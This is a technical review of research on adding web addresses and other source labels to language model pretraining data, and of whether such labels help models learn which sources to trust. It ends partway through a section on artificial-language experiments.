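# Source Information in Language Model Pretraining: Can Models Learn Which Venues to Trust?

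## What a source is, and three ways it can change what a model does

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model learns about language and a great deal about the world from trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. Developers usually remove the web address, publisher, author and date from that text, so the model receives the same input whether a paragraph came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous forum. Several research groups have tried leaving some of this information in, most often by putting a page's web address in front of its text. One aim is to make training cheaper. The larger hope is that a model could learn which sources to trust, roughly as people do when they read widely and notice who turns out to be right.

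Ordinary pretraining handles text from very different sources in the same way. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears on the web in biographies and also in memes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, give the example of a peer-reviewed theorem and a passing exchange on a forum. Both groups point out that a human reader would have known where each text came from. Human readers use that knowledge for several purposes, and a model might learn one of these uses without the others.

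### How pretraining works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next and charges a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.1 costs 2.3. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the penalty shrinks, and moves on to more text. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ the loss is

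loss = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Truth does not appear anywhere in this formula. The loss falls when the model predicts the text better, and the text may be wrong.

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web for text themselves. Large-scale crawling is expensive, so many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 of those snapshots. DCLM-baseline, another open corpus built from Common Crawl, holds about 4 trillion tokens in 3 billion documents.

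### What the corpora record, and where it goes missing

A crawl starts with a lot of source information. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes three kinds of file: WARC files with the raw page and the server's headers, WAT files with metadata and links, and WET files with the plain text. Even WET files keep the page's address and crawl date in a short header above the text, as a sample record from Common Crawl shows.

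Source information is first lost during text extraction. Developers of recent corpora tend to skip the ready-made plain text, which is full of menus and boilerplate, and run their own extraction software on the raw pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, found that using either of two such tools raised its main test score by at least 2.5 points over the ready-made text. But raw pages also contain a title, meta tags (where many publishers put the author's name and the publication date) and links, some of which point to the source of a claim. Extraction software is designed to keep the prose, so it removes much of this information along with the menus.

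The remaining data is a table with one row per document. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, each row has the text, an identifier, the name of the snapshot, the web address, the crawl date, a file path, the language with a confidence score, and a token count. The sample row is a note about a peanut-flavoured cream with jam, crawled from a British recipe site on 15 October 2021. The DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline* page lists the address, the crawl date, the server's IP address, several checksums and the score from a quality filter. Neither corpus has a column for author, publisher or date of publication. The publisher can often be guessed from the address, but the crawl date can be a misleading guide to when a page was written, because a crawler may fetch the page decades later.

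Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, also removes source information. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes cutting 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion by deleting exact copies, then to 9.8 billion by deleting near-copies. The developers kept the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, whereas Penedo and colleagues kept one at random. Under either rule, the surviving address may belong to a mirror site or an aggregator instead of the page that published the text first. Some corpora do count the copies. Hugging Face's FinePDFs, a 2025 corpus of text from PDF files, includes a duplicate count and the size of each cluster of near-copies, but no column records who copied whom or why.

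The address is usually kept until the final step before training, when software converts the text into tokens. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Datasets*, a guide to one widely used toolkit, shows sample records with a source field ("www.nvidia.com") and a title, but says that all fields except the text are "not saved or used in training". The default pretraining format for Levanter, another training library, also reads only the text, according to its *Dataset Format Reference*. The sample records in NVIDIA's *Data Preparation* contain only text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) write more generally in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that source, author, timestamps and topic tags are "systematically discarded during preprocessing".

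Until that step, developers use addresses to filter pages. Both the FineWeb and the Olmo 3 pipelines check them against blocklists to keep out adult sites and, for Olmo 3, spam. The address therefore helps decide which pages the model learns from, but it is left out of the training text. Adding it back would be easy, since it is stored in a column alongside the text. Adding a page's author or history of copying would require going back to the raw pages, and even those would often not be enough to determine it.

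### Credibility and the things that resemble it

Provenance is the record of where a text came from: its address, publisher, author, date and copying history. The venue is the site or publication where the text appeared, so a web domain identifies the venue but leaves out most of the provenance. Repost context is the information that a text is a copy, quotation or share of something earlier, along with any comment from the person sharing it. That comment can reverse the meaning, as when someone quotes a paragraph under the words "look at this nonsense" to reject its claim.

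In this report, a source's credibility is how likely its claims are to be true, and trust is how far a model goes along with the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) follows an older usage common in communication research. It defines source credibility as an attitude towards whoever a message comes from, which may rest on general assumptions about that kind of source or on what third parties report. We use separate words because attitudes can be mistaken, and the question for pretraining is whether a model's attitudes match the facts. Credibility also varies by subject. For example, a forum of bridge engineers may be very reliable about load limits but unreliable about opening dates.

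Three other properties are easier to measure than credibility, and developers sometimes lean on them in its place.

Popularity is the oldest of these stand-ins. OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. This rule includes a widely shared joke about Tim Cook but excludes a correct page in a county archive that nobody linked to.

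In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, official status was separate from credibility. The researchers showed models two conflicting descriptions of a fictional person or building, designed to be equally plausible, and attributed them to invented sources. Some of these were government agencies, with names like "Civil Registry of" followed by a fictional town. Models leaned towards an agency's version over a private individual's, even though the agencies had no record of accuracy.

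Writing quality is perhaps the most tempting substitute, because a program can judge it from the text alone. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model score sample pages from 0 to 5. The prompt, reproduced in the *FineWeb Datasheet*, awards points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear style. None of the five points depends on whether the page is correct, so a well-written lesson with a wrong date could still score 5. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) deliberately produced text like this by swapping names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The resulting text was still grammatical but factually wrong.

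### Fitting text, and fitting text given its source

Write x for a document and s for a label that describes its source. Ordinary pretraining is source-blind: it fits P(x), the probability of the text. Metadata conditioning, which means training a model to predict a document after showing it a label, fits P(x | s), the probability of the text given its source. The loss hardly changes:

loss = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, s)

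In the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, s is the domain name. Each training document opens with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and the loss covers only the tokens after it, so the model isn't trained to predict the address. The last tenth of training is a cooldown on text without labels, which they added because models trained only on labelled text did worse without a label. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a standard one with a third less training data. Li and colleagues use a coarser s, the type of source. A small language model reads the address and the text and picks a type from a list that includes academic, government, media, community and personal. It also labels the kind of content and how long it is likely to stay valid.

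The two distributions are tied together. Averaging over all sources, each weighted by its share of the corpus, recovers the source-blind one:

P(x) = Σ P(s) · P(x | s)

Partway through a document the same identity holds with updated weights:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(s | text so far) · P(next token | text so far, s)

The second line matters because a model that isn't given source labels can still infer something about the source from the text. Spelling, tone and layout identify a forum post within a sentence or two, and a model that predicts well will in effect have guessed the source by then. A label therefore adds most at the start of a document and wherever the style doesn't reveal the source. It helps the model predict what sort of text will follow, but contains no information about whether that sort of text is true.

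### One bridge, nine pages

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and only nine pages in a model's training corpus mention the date. One page, on the county archive's website, has the right year. The other eight are forum posts with the wrong year, 1923, each worded differently enough that deduplication keeps them all. Source labels could change what the model does with these pages in three ways.

**Effect 1 is that the model predicts text differently depending on its source.** The model continues "The bridge opened in" with 1932 if the archive's address comes before it, and with 1923 if the forum's address does. Researchers call putting a label before a prompt in this way "conditional inference".

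**Effect 2 is learning more from some sources than from others during training.** A model internalises a claim if it later treats the claim as true when answering questions without the document at hand. It shows effect 2 if it internalises the archive's claim more readily than the forum's because of where each appeared. When asked a question with no source label, it would give 1932 more weight than one page in nine would warrant.

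**Effect 3 is relying on some sources in a prompt more than others.** For example, a user pastes in two passages about a different bridge, one from an archive and one from a forum, that give different years. The model has no memorized information about that bridge, and it answers with the archive's year.

It is tempting to read effect 1 as evidence of effect 2. The bridge shows why that fails. Let q be the probability that a source-blind model gives to 1932. Its average loss on the year, over the nine pages, is

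−(1/9) log q − (8/9) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 1/9. The best a source-blind model can do is therefore to give 1923 a probability of 8/9, at a cost of about 0.35 per page. A model that somehow knew better and put 0.9 on 1932 would pay about 2.06, nearly six times as much. On these pages the objective punishes the right answer.

If each page is labeled with its source, the model learns that the archive has 1932 and the forum has 1923, and its loss on the year drops to zero. If someone then asks, without a label, when the bridge opened, the model has to average over the sources it might be continuing. With the corpus proportions as weights, the probability of 1923 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9, the same as before the labels were added.

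| Model and prompt | Probability of 1932 | Probability of 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-blind, plain question | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| Labelled, archive address in front | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled, forum address in front | 0 | 1 |
| Labelled, plain question | 1/9 | 8/9 |

So effect 1 can be at full strength while effect 2 is absent. The last row is only one possible outcome, however. A model that has seen only labelled text has had no training on what to do without a label, so it has to extrapolate. A cooldown provides that training. If the nine pages appear again in the cooldown, the loss pulls the model towards 8/9. If they do not, the answer depends on how the model generalises from other text, which leaves room for effect 2. For example, if the archive's claims on other subjects tended to agree with the unlabelled text and the forum's did not, a model that learned this could lower its loss by relying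 on the archive.

The wording of the question also matters. If a formally phrased question is r times as likely to appear on an archive page as in a forum post, the probability of 1932 becomes r/(r + 8), which reaches one half at r = 8. A model with no preference for the archive could therefore give the right year when asked formally, just because it infers from the wording that the text is more likely to be from an archive page.

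*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a roughly linear relation, present from early in training, between how often a fact occurs in the corpus and how reliably the model recalls it. This is consistent with real models copying frequencies, but it does not cover contradictory claims. Krestnikov tested those by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that copied frequencies would give exactly 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and it was even closer to 50% when the solutions were equal in length. When the errors were random,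 the share reached 59.0% in the largest of the four models, which had 86 million parameters, but stayed below 50% in the smaller ones.

Models did come to favor the truth slightly under one single-rule corruption of a different design (the correct share was 55.6% at the largest size), and Krestnikov's two attempts to show why models filter some errors and not others both failed. Still, a correct solution in mathematics follows from the problem, whereas nothing else on the page determines the bridge's opening year, so it is hard to see what would lead a source-blind model to prefer the right one. A baseline of 8/9 for the bridge seems about right. It may even give the archive too much weight, since Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the tokens in the training mix for Olmo 3, and general web pages make up 76%.

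Developers can already make a model learn more from the archive by a blunter method, showing it the page more often. With k copies of the archive page in training, the source-blind probability of 1932 becomes k/(k + 8), so nine copies are enough to make 1932 the more likely answer. *Olmo 3* does something similar when its pipeline repeats documents that score well for quality. This method needs no source label, and it teaches the model to prefer claims that appear more often. A fair test of effect 2 therefore has to keep the number of exposures equal and change only the label on each claim.

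Effect 3 needs a different test, because the conflicting texts are in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues record the probability that a model assigns to answer A when the two passages have no attribution, record it again after attaching a source to each passage, and subtract the first number from the second. The subjects are fictional, so the model has no memory of the right answer. Across 13 openly available models, government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users.

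A model can learn a ranking like this without source labels in pretraining, because the ordinary prose it trains on is full of phrases such as "according to the ministry" and "some guy online reckons". The ranking is also weak evidence of what the model internalised during pretraining. A model can follow the archive every time both passages are in its context and still answer 1923 when asked about the bridge without them, because that answer depends on nine pages from its training data, which it may have seen without their addresses.

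## Training with the web address in front of the text

Researchers began labelling training text years before they hoped labels might teach models which sources to trust. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues introduced CTRL, a language model whose training documents began with "control codes", such as the domain the text came from. Changing the code in front of a prompt changed the kind of text the model produced. Gao and colleagues, who credit CTRL with the idea, list successors that used other labels, including timestamps, the document's language and a page's HTML markup. CTRL was designed to let users control the output, so they had to supply a label to benefit from it.

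Gao and colleagues instead wanted a model trained with source labels to do better on ordinary prompts, which have no labels. This goal is closer to the question of trust, because few people who ask when a bridge opened will type a website's name first.

### The recipe

Their method, MeCo (short for "Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown"), puts a line with the domain name at the start of each document. The loss skips that line because, in preliminary experiments, training the model to predict it slightly lowered later test scores. The last tenth of training is a cooldown on documents without the line. The cooldown continues the same run with the same learning rate schedule, and in the DCLM experiments it uses pages the model has not yet seen.

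Training software packs several documents into one long sequence, and in many runs the model can draw on the previous document while predicting the next, even though the two are unrelated. Gao and colleagues blocked this for both MeCo and the standard model. Blocking it raised the standard model's average test score from 55.0 to 55.7 but MeCo's only from 56.6 to 56.7, perhaps because the web address already marks the start of a new document. Their main comparison therefore uses the stronger of two possible baselines. Without blocking, MeCo's gain would have been 1.6 points instead of 1.0.

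The main experiment compared two models of 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, one with the MeCo recipe and one without. Both were tested on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, covering areas such as school science, academic subjects and everyday physical and social reasoning, with five solved examples in each prompt and no source label. The MeCo model averaged 56.7% and the standard model 55.7%. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7%, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo needs a third less data. A standard model trained on the best 70% of a larger pool, as ranked by a quality classifier, averaged 56.0%.

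The improvement in test scores did not come with better overall prediction of web text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, is lower when a model predicts text better. On held-out text it was 13.3 for MeCo, 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues take this as another case where perplexity is a poor guide to test scores.

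The unlabelled text was essential. A model trained with labels from start to finish averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. Its score fell from 64.8% to 37.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but by only about two points on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Scattering the same 10% of unlabelled text throughout training, instead of saving it for the end, gave an average of 56.4%. Lengthening the cooldown to 20% gave 56.8%, and 30% gave 56.2%. The differences between these ways of supplying unlabelled text are too small to rank them.

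### How firm is a one-point gain?

Gao and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on 1,000 questions per task. If a model's true score on a task is p, its measured score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for p = 0.557 and n = 1,000 is 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over ten tasks brings this down to 0.5 points. The difference between two models then has a standard error of 0.7 points, if their errors are independent. On that assumption, two equally good models would differ by a point or more about 15% of the time.

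The errors are probably not independent, because both models presumably answered the same questions and found many of the same ones hard. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.5 points. The gain is then two standard errors, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This covers only random variation from the choice of test questions. Training also involves chance, since different random starting values or a different page order would have produced a slightly different model. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. These are reassuringly close, but the three runs shared the first 90% of training, so the check could not detect variation that arises earlier. Gao and colleagues did not repeat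 a MeCo run.

Their experiments with other model sizes and other corpora are better evidence. C4 and RefinedWeb are older web corpora, and DCLM-baseline is a filtered version of a RefinedWeb reproduction.

| Parameters | Corpus | Training tokens | Standard | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM-baseline | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM-baseline | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
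| 3 billion | DCLM-baseline | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM-baseline | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

MeCo scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. If labels made no difference and the comparisons were independent, MeCo would win all six by chance once in 64 tries. The comparisons overlap in their data and test questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, but the gain still seems likely to be real and smaller than one point.

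The claimed saving in data is less certain than the gain itself. The standard model improved by 1.0 point with 80 billion more tokens. If its score rose linearly between those two results and MeCo's true gain were 0.5 points, MeCo would match a standard model trained on 200 billion tokens, and the saving would be a fifth instead of a third.

The results also vary a lot between tasks. Two of the ten, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 85% of the net gain in the main experiment. MeCo's scores on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which both consist of school science questions, rose in all six comparisons. Its score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell in four of the six. This might mean that labels mainly help with textbook facts, but there is a fair chance of finding some pattern among ten tasks by coincidence.

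TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence of whether a model has learned which sources to trust, at least for models of this size. A gain is easy to misread as a sign of such learning because the questions invite popular misconceptions. MeCo scored 3.3 points above the standard model in the main experiment and 7.5 points above it on C4, but below it at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Worse models also sometimes scored higher. The standard model's score fell from 39.1% after 16 billion tokens to 35.2% after 160 billion, while its average over all ten tasks rose by seven points. The model trained with labels throughout had by far the worst average but scored 41.0% on TruthfulQA, more than MeCo did.

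None of the other nine tasks includes a claim on which reliable and unreliable sources disagree. The gain could come from the model giving more weight to reliable sources (effect 2), or just as well from it learning everything a little faster.

### A larger saving and a failed replication

Fan and colleagues tried the same idea on models of nearly the same size, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They used the full address as the label, including the path after the domain name, and put it between two new tokens that mark its start and end. When a long document spanned several training sequences, they repeated the address at the start of each one. They left the label empty for a tenth of the documents throughout training instead of using a cooldown, so they could test the model without labels at any point.

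With five solved examples in the prompt, this model averaged 47.8% over nine tasks, against 46.7% for standard training. It reached the standard model's final average after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the standard model used. A control model trained with the two marker tokens and nothing between them also averaged 46.7%, so the benefit came from the address, not the markers.

They then ran MeCo on the same data, and it averaged 46.7%, level with standard training. When they removed the solved examples from the prompt, MeCo fell half a point below the standard model, and their own full-address model's advantage shrank to 0.2 points.

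Fan and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: differences in the dataset, the model and the testing software. Gao and colleagues had used OLMES, a test suite in which each question is tried in two formats and the better result is kept, whereas Fan and colleagues used another standard package, LM-Eval-Harness. The software can't be the whole explanation, since Fan and colleagues did find a gain for the full address using LM-Eval-Harness.

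The dataset is a more plausible explanation. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a classifier judged educational, which excludes most jokes and sales pages, so a domain name adds less information about the text. But MeCo helped about as much on DCLM-baseline as on the less filtered RefinedWeb, which suggests that filtering alone doesn't remove the benefit. The training settings also differed. Gao and colleagues used a peak learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, that was ten times higher, and neither group tested whether that matters.

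The choice of label may also have mattered. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of an address separately, using the same model size and corpus. Average scores were 47.7% with the full address, 47.2% with the domain alone, 46.9% with the path alone, and 46.6% with the uninformative "https://". If the failed MeCo run used only domain names, as the original recipe does, the shorter label could explain about half of the shortfall. The groups disagree here too, since Gao and colleagues had seen almost no difference between full addresses (56.8%) and domains (56.7%).

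For a model meant to learn about venues, the half-point gain from the domain matters more than the one-point gain from the full address. A path often contains the page's title, and the model can copy words from it when predicting the text. *Beyond URLs* attributes the faster fall in training loss with full addresses to this copying. Copying helps with prediction, but it teaches the model about the page's topic rather than the site's reliability.

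The result for full addresses is in one respect firmer than anything in the MeCo experiments, because the 47.7% is a mean over three runs with different random seeds. The standard model had only one run, but its score is unlikely to be a fluke, since the control with empty markers, the run with "https://" alone and two runs with very coarse labels all scored between 46.6% and 46.7%. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that putting an address in front of the text can speed up training for models of this size. It is still unclear whether a domain name is enough and whether the unlabelled text should come at the end.

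### Labels in training and labels in the prompt

A model trained with labels might do better because it learned more, or only because it receives the right label in testing. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated these explanations in *MAPLE* by varying the labels independently in training and testing. They trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without a header giving each article's web address, country and continent. There was no cooldown.

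The main test used questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Each question was asked twice, with a different country named in the prompt's header, and the pair counted as correct if the model's preference shifted towards the right answer both times. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the one trained without labels got 6.0% of pairs correct and the one trained with them got 7.8%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Training with labels therefore added about two or three percentage points, far less than increasing the model's size did. Each result comes from a single training run.

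Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains in how often the model chose the right answer for a given country, of 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion. These figures compare a model with labels at both stages to one with labels at neither, so they include the help the model gets from reading the country's name in the prompt. Most of the gain is effect 1, described earlier, in which the model predicts different text when the stated source is different.

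Their perplexity measurements do suggest that training with labels helps somewhat even when the test text has none. Models trained on a single continent's news predicted new articles from that continent best when they had labels in both training and testing, and worst when they had none. Models with labels at only one stage fell in between, and labels in testing appeared to help more than labels in training. The address alone gave nearly all of the benefit, since it often reveals the country through an ending such as ".jp" or through the name of the newspaper. But labels could not make up for missing text, and models trained without a continent's news predicted that news worse, with or without a label.

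### Putting the label at the end

A label can also go after the document. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues appended the metadata and kept its loss, so that the model had to work out the label from the text it had just read. As before, they left out the label a tenth of the time. With x for the document and s for the label, the training loss becomes

loss = − log P(x) − log P(s | x)

The first term is ordinary pretraining without source information, because the model predicts the text before it sees the label. The second term rewards the model for recognising what kind of document it has read. Fan and colleagues hoped this extra task would lead the model to build a more informative internal summary of each document.

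Appending a label to the end of the text helped somewhat. The best label was a short description of each page's topic and format, written by another language model, which raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%. A coarse quality score raised it to 47.1%. With either label, the model matched the standard model's 100-billion-token result after 80 billion tokens, which is half the reduction in tokens that a full web address gives when placed in front. Appending the web address itself had almost no effect (46.8%).

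Appending the address still changed the model's internal activations. Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers to guess from these activations which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. The classifiers did better on models trained with addresses, whether before or after the text, than on the standard model. So a model can become better at recognising who wrote something without scoring noticeably higher on general tests.

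An appended address would not help much with the bridge with nine pages. The model predicts the year before it reaches the address, so its best prediction on those pages still gives 1932 a probability of one in nine. The model also would not have been trained to use an address placed in front of a question. Predicting the address teaches it to tell an archive from a forum, which it would need to do to judge credibility, but doesn't teach it to prefer the archive's date.

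### Source labels in a 196-billion-parameter model

All of these experiments used small models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with source labels. The model has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens. It has roughly 25 times as many parameters as the largest model Gao and colleagues trained, and its pretraining used more than 100 times as much text as their main experiment.

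Each training example starts with a readable string that gives the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source. StepFun gives no examples of the last two. "Domain" could mean a subject area, and "source" could be anything from a website to the name of a dataset, so it is unclear whether the model could tell one news site from another by its label.

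StepFun handles the loss in two stages. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model has to predict the label as well as the text:

loss = − log P(s) − log P(x | s)

After that the label stays in place but StepFun masks its loss, which leaves only − log P(x | s), as in MeCo. The reasoning is that the model has probably learned to use the labels by then, so the rest of training should go toward predicting the text. Gao and colleagues had masked the label's loss from the start. Before the masking begins, the model must predict both label and text, as in the appending method, but here the label comes first, so the model has to guess it before reading any text.

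This is weak evidence that labels work. The appendix that describes them cites earlier research on their benefits but reports no comparison with an unlabelled run. It also doesn't mention a cooldown, though later training on other material may have served the same purpose if that material had no labels. The base model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Base, which has about three times as many parameters. But StepFun also ran its own web crawler, sorted pages into quality tiers and built a special collection of knowledge-dense text, so it is impossible to tell how much the labels contributed. The case does show that labels can be used in a training run of this size, and that a commercial developer thought them worth using.

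Most developers say little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how many others do the same. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 models from 17 families, with a cutoff of late August 2026. It classed 27 of them as "open weights", meaning that anyone can download the model but access to the materials used to develop it is limited. The other 14 came with substantial access to training code and to data or information about it. The audit generally included only models with an official technical report or paper, so it leaves out developers that publish less. For a later StepFun model, Step 3.7 Flash, NVIDIA's *stepfun-ai / step-3-7-flash* page lists text and images as training data but gives the quantity of images as "Undisclosed". A report that doesn't mention source labels is therefore poor evidence that the developer didn't use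 them.

Only a fully documented training run can show whether a particular model was trained with source labels. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes one such run, on 400 billion tokens drawn from DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of source code. The developers join the documents with a separator token and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, and they describe no step that adds a source label. Adding a label at the top of each document would not be enough, because a window can begin in the middle of a document and leave out the label. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every sequence with a new document, which meant discarding some text.

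## Whether the address conveys quality or only groups documents

When training with web addresses improves a model, the model may have learned which websites to believe. But an address also shows which pages come from the same place, and that alone might make the text easier to learn from. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing the address label and checking whether the improvement remains.

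### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with six other kinds of label, keeping the cooldown on unlabelled text each time. In one run they replaced each domain name with its own random string, so pages from the same site still shared a label, but a meaningless one.

| Label in front of each document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | | 55.7 |
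| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Domain name and path | the same, plus the page's title | 56.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Ending of the domain only | org | 56.2 |
| Most frequent 0.2% of domains, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.4 |
| Most frequent 2% of domains, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.3 |
| Topic written by another language model | technology leader biography | 56.6 |

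The random strings did as well as the real names. Swapping each name for its own string loses no information about which pages belong together. If h(s) is the string that stands for source s, and no two sources share a string, then

P(x | h(s)) = P(x | s)

and the best possible predictions are the same. The swap does remove everything a name could convey before the model has read any of the site's pages. The model can no longer guess from ".gov" that an unfamiliar site belongs to a government, or connect a newspaper's address with other pages that praise or mock that newspaper. Since the gain survived, it doesn't seem to depend on what the names mean or on what the rest of the web says about each site.

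The model could still learn how reliable each group is from the group's contents. Suppose the county archive is relabeled "k4tz" and the bridge forum "9wqe". If the claims under k4tz mostly agree with the rest of the corpus and those under 9wqe often don't, a model could learn the difference as easily as it could with the real names.

Learning about a site from its contents takes many pages, though, and most sites have few. The most frequent 0.2% of domains have more than about 1,000 pages each and supply 42% of the corpus. The most frequent 2% have more than 100 each and supply 65%. The model therefore has few pages to learn from for each of the other 98% of domains, which together supply about a third of the corpus. When Gao and colleagues labelled only the larger sites, the gain was 0.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the run, instead of one point. They read this as a sign that labels for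 small sites help too. But the score was slightly lower in the run with more of the corpus labelled, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

The result with topic labels is harder to explain by credibility. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, generated a label of a few words from the start of each page. A topic doesn't identify a website, so the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with these labels couldn't have used them to track the record of any particular site, yet it scored 56.6. It might have tracked kinds of source, because Llama was also prompted for genre and produced labels such as "gaming forum".

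All these comparisons rest on single training runs. The standard error of the difference between two runs is at least half a point, as for the main result, so this experiment could miss a full-point difference in either direction between real names and random strings. Scores on OpenBookQA, the school science test with the largest gain, hint that it matters whether a label tells sites apart, though the pattern could be chance. The three models with a distinct label for every site scored between 51.2% and 51.8%, and the four with other labels scored between 47.6% and 49.0%.

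Gao and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources (effect 2), or it may only organise what it reads better, without learning which groups are good. StepFun says its own labels help because they reduce uncertainty about the text that follows, making it easier to predict, which doesn't involve trust.

### Labels that state the quality outright

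If addresses help because they indicate quality, a direct quality label should help at least as much. Fan and colleagues tested this in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, using FineWeb-Edu's educational scores as labels. The corpus includes only pages that score 3 or more out of 5, so the label had three possible values. The model trained with these labels averaged 46.6%, against 46.7% for standard training.

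In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used a finer version of the same score, a whole number from 25 to 50, and the average rose to 47.3% (three runs). The model matched the standard model's final result after 60 billion of the 100 billion tokens, the same reduction as with full addresses. Topic and format labels had no effect when a classifier chose them from a fixed list (46.7%), but they helped when a language model wrote a free-form description of each page (47.3%). Fan and colleagues conclude that a label has to be fine-grained to speed up training.

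The number of possible labels can't be the whole explanation. The fixed list's 24 topics and 24 formats made 576 combinations, far more than the finer quality score's 26 values, but the list still didn't help. Each coarse label had only one run, so some of the difference may be chance.

Fan and colleagues also combined addresses with quality scores. With the coarse score, the model averaged 46.1%, which is worse than with no label. With the finer score, it learned faster at first but ended up level with standard training. These results don't fit any simple account, because adding a score should make little difference if an address mainly reveals quality, and should help if the two carry different information. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model infers from addresses may conflict with the groups that researchers define.

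Fan and colleagues put the same five newly created tokens in front of documents throughout the corpus. These tokens carried no information about a page's source, topic or quality, yet the average still rose to 47.1%, two-fifths of the gain from full addresses. They then measured the model's attention to the tokens, meaning how heavily it drew on each one while processing a document. Attention differed between documents of high and low quality, but not clearly between topics or formats. The researchers infer that the model had learned to sort text by quality without being given quality labels.

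But attention can be a misleading guide to what helps a model. When the label was a full address, most of the model's attention went to "https://", which had no benefit on its own. Much less went to the domain and the path, which had raised the average by 0.5 and 0.2 points when each was used alone. It is also unclear why five meaningless tokens should help when the equally uninformative "https://" did not.

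The most direct evidence that addresses convey quality comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict which of three quality levels a document belonged to from the models' internal activations. The classifiers did best on models trained with full addresses or finer quality scores, and worst on the standard model. Training with addresses therefore seems to help a model represent quality more clearly. But the levels were again based on educational scores, which don't measure accuracy. A model can also represent quality without giving better pages more weight when it learns facts.

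### What labels cost when the prompt is short

Even if a model has learned what text from each source is usually like, it must still infer the source of unlabelled text. Training with labels might weaken that ability, because the model doesn't have to infer a source it is given. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, which let them control exactly what a label revealed.

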